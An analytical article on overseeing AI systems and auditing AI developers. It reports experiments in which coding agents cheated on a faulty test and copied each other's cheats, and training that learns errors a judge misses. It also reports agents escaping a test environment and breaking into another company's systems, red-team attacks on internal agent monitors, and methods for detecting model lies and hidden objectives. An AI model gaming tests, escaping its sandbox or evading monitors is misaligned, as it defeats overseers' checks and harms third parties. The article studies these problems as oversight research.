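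A single sentence could have a similar effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in a team with an empty record and were not told this. The statement was true, and cheating was still banned.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After seeing one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

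It is less clear whether the habit of cheating lasts. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

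Models varied a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, as one of Hurwicz's intervenors would. But Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse to copy cheats.

### How AI differs from institutions

Known-answer tests are much easier to run on AI judges than on human inspectors. A company could give its billing judge 1,000 programs with planted errors in an afternoon. If the judge missed 50, the company could estimate its miss rate for errors of that kind at 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Collecting as much evidence about a human inspector, at one planted fault a month, would take 83 years. The company could also repeat the test after every change to the judge's instructions, and the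 judge would retain nothing from the previous round unless someone had trained it on the results.

A model's copies are also identical, so testing one copy reveals more about the others than testing one inspector reveals about other inspectors. But like Gujarat's audit firms, the copies can behave very differently in different circumstances, as they did in Vaid's experiments. A company that tests its judge in isolation may learn little about how it will behave among other agents whose work it can see.

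Training also searches for weaknesses much more thoroughly than most people do. A factory manager might think of a few ways to fool an inspector in a year, while a model in training can make millions of attempts. The training software reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks no one planned. The miss rate the company measured beforehand can become out of date as the model learns to produce the kinds of errors the judge misses. Retesting the judge on the original 1,000 programs would not reveal this, so the company would have to check some of the model's new programs against real invoices.

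Speed is another difference. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that agents may eventually interact with one another more than with people. An auditor who visits three times a year can keep up with a factory, but a team of agents could copy a cheat many times before a person read the first report.

AI judges from different companies are often trained on much of the same text, which may be one reason their errors overlap. Human auditors also share textbooks and training courses, but they work in different places and learn from different mistakes. If a popular AI judge gets a tax rule on refunds wrong, every company that uses it will approve the same faulty programs. A second judge trained on the same web pages may well approve them too.

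## Who audits AI developers, and who checks those auditors?

If two AI judges are likely to approve the same faulty program, a developer that wants an independent opinion needs people from outside, as does anyone else who wants to know whether its models are safe. As of December 2026, outsiders can examine AI companies mostly because the companies have agreed to it.

### Who examines what

AI developers write the first assessment of their own models' risks. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports arguing how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Developers have the most data about their models, but they also have the most to gain from a reassuring conclusion.

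METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI-written code, is the best-known outside evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has also tested companies' own monitors. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to watch AI agents inside the company, and a similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October. Like undercover tests at airports, both exercises found new weaknesses.

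Governments run and fund institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An institute can take part in a joint test without measuring anything itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In 2025, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

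Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

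European rules have more force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators but makes exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified one after searching. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, appoint its own experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

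California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these narrowly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that this reporting requirement did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact their report.

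| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who inspects the auditor | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own risk report | The developer | The developer | Its own models and data | Outsiders it invites | The developer decides |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Internal records and interviews | Nobody | Publicity |
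| Joint tests by government institutes | Governments | Mostly governments | Models, by running them | Their own governments | A published report |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not set in the December commitments | Not set | No penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Whoever chooses | Models | The Commission can review the results | Fines or limits on the model |
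| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | Nobody | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or its own framework |

The accord's auditors are in the weakest position on paper, since they appear to depend on client fees, as the bond-rating agencies did. Much will depend on whom the companies hire. Anthropic already has several evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for choosing them. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services based on its models. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on that income, but Arthur Andersen was also much larger than its account with Enron.

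### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest any outsider has come to auditing how fast a developer is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. If models help build their successors, the people who oversee a developer may have less and less time to react.

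In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

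The public wording was literally accurate on that indicator, since a speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. Even a careful reader could not have corrected that impression from the public report. METR could because it had the underlying figures.

METR also made its own estimate, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own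 work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a model to train.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. The review may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone does not establish that.

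METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. An evaluator trading leniency for access would probably not have published that finding.

### What readers still cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In exchange, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what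 they covered.

This is much better than silent redaction because readers know where the gaps are. But they still cannot judge whether the hidden evidence better supports a speed-up of 2 or 1.4. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR in turn had to rely on information from Anthropic. The company could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that it was more open than METR expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it conducted an unusually thorough review of documents but did not test the models' abilities itself. The review exposed a misleading summary, but an internal benchmark that scored a model wrongly would be much harder to spot.

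Deliberate deception would be harder still for an auditor to detect. METR's first such exercise, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that models might undermine Anthropic's work. METR said afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. There is no evidence that Anthropic tried, but METR could not fully rule it out, and readers cannot rule it out from METR's conclusions.

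### Why developers hold evidence back

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is commercial, but it also concerns safety, because someone who worries that AI research is accelerating dangerously should not want a company to publish instructions for accelerating it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made this argument while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

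Security is another good reason to limit evaluators' access. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR for using AI models, and in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Each evaluator with access like an employee's gives attackers another target. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access to a model can let people extract its training data or copy its abilities.

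These reasons justify keeping some evidence from the public. They are weaker reasons for withholding it from an evaluator who can protect it, and Anthropic has largely accepted this by giving METR access. The harder problem is that the company decides what is too sensitive to publish and has a stake in the decision. An evaluator can check those decisions if it sees the unredacted version. In March, METR (2026) commented on the redactions to Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But for the February risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

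In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private judgment at all. She thinks outside evaluators are valuable but that talk of auditing is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against settled rules. If experts are still working out what counts as evidence, many of them need to see it. I find this persuasive for data on how models behave, but less so for details of how to train them faster, which apparently make up much of what Anthropic withheld.

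### Should evaluators need a license?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

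The argument for licensing evaluators is that a company required to hire one could otherwise choose the most agreeable. A regulator could refuse a license to firms that lack expertise or have a stake in the developer. An evaluator could also lose its license for signing a false report, which matters because few evaluators could pay for the damage a dangerous model might cause.

One argument against licensing evaluators is that competent ones are scarce. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Studying that question at all six signatories of the accord would take about three person-years, and there are many other questions. Licensing could also shut out university researchers and small nonprofits while favoring large consulting firms that can handle the paperwork. Cotra's doubts apply here too, since a licensing exam would have to test people on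 methods that experts do not yet trust. A government could also revoke the license of an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

Experience with other auditors suggests that both sides may be overrating the license itself. Gujarat's environmental auditors needed certificates before and after the reforms that made them more accurate. Auditors of American companies must register with the PCAOB, which also inspects their audits. A law could require similar inspections of AI evaluators' work without limiting who may become an evaluator. Without such inspections, a regulator would rarely have grounds to revoke a license.

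### What researchers propose

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depended on how institutions chose, protected and supervised the auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini, surveyed 152 people who worked on or near algorithmic audits. It recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings so that others could review them, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised independent auditors, but the deadlines don't cover publishing the findings or evaluating the auditors.

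More recently, Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits to try to specify more exactly what auditors need. They varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power its detection method had. More queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly replaced a model's real answer with its answer to another input. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and further layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

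Developers and auditors can therefore bargain over access. A company that will not expose a model's internals could offer more queries for a fairness audit, but more queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected tampering. The first two audits used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so these trade-offs may not hold for the largest systems. Goyal and colleagues cite a more realistic exercise that gives some support for the value of deeper access. Teams tried to find a hidden objective in a language model, and a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded while a team with ordinary outside access did not.

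*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether an auditor is independent with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls and pays the auditor, how many AI components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

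METR's assessment shows how strict this grading is. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it controlled the records that METR read, so the evidence would probably get a grade of at most 1. METR also used its free allowance of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. If those models made mistakes that nobody checked by other means, the grade for shared components could fall to 0. Yet METR corrected a misleading impression that no better-graded audit had corrected. A low grade is useful for judging what an audit could miss, but much less useful for judging whether its criticisms are right.

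A top grade also wouldn't mean that the auditor saw everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a system that recorded the contents of public web addresses but stopped reading at about 8.4 million bytes. A tamper-proof record of a longer page would cover only its beginning. They therefore want auditors to declare what each record covers and what it leaves out. This would also help readers of company assessments, where a missing model or an untested use is easy to overlook.

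The AI tools that auditors use need checking too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 71 auditors attacked a shopping assistant. AI assistance raised the success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Practitioners who reviewed the results wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents as well.

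Adan and colleagues add the condition that evaluators must be able to keep operating. An evaluator that is free to publish may still avoid a finding that could lead a developer to deny it access to the next model. Donors made about $71 million in new commitments to METR in the six months to August 2026, but that money cannot get it into a company that stops inviting it. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. The European Commission has such a right for its own evaluations, but METR and the auditors hired under the accord do not.

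None of these arrangements includes a regular check of an evaluator's work by someone who sees the same evidence. For METR's assessment, a second team could have received the unredacted data, made its own estimate before reading METR's, and published only that estimate and how much it trusted the data. Anthropic would have had to trust a few more people with its secrets, but readers would have learned whether another team also arrived at about two.
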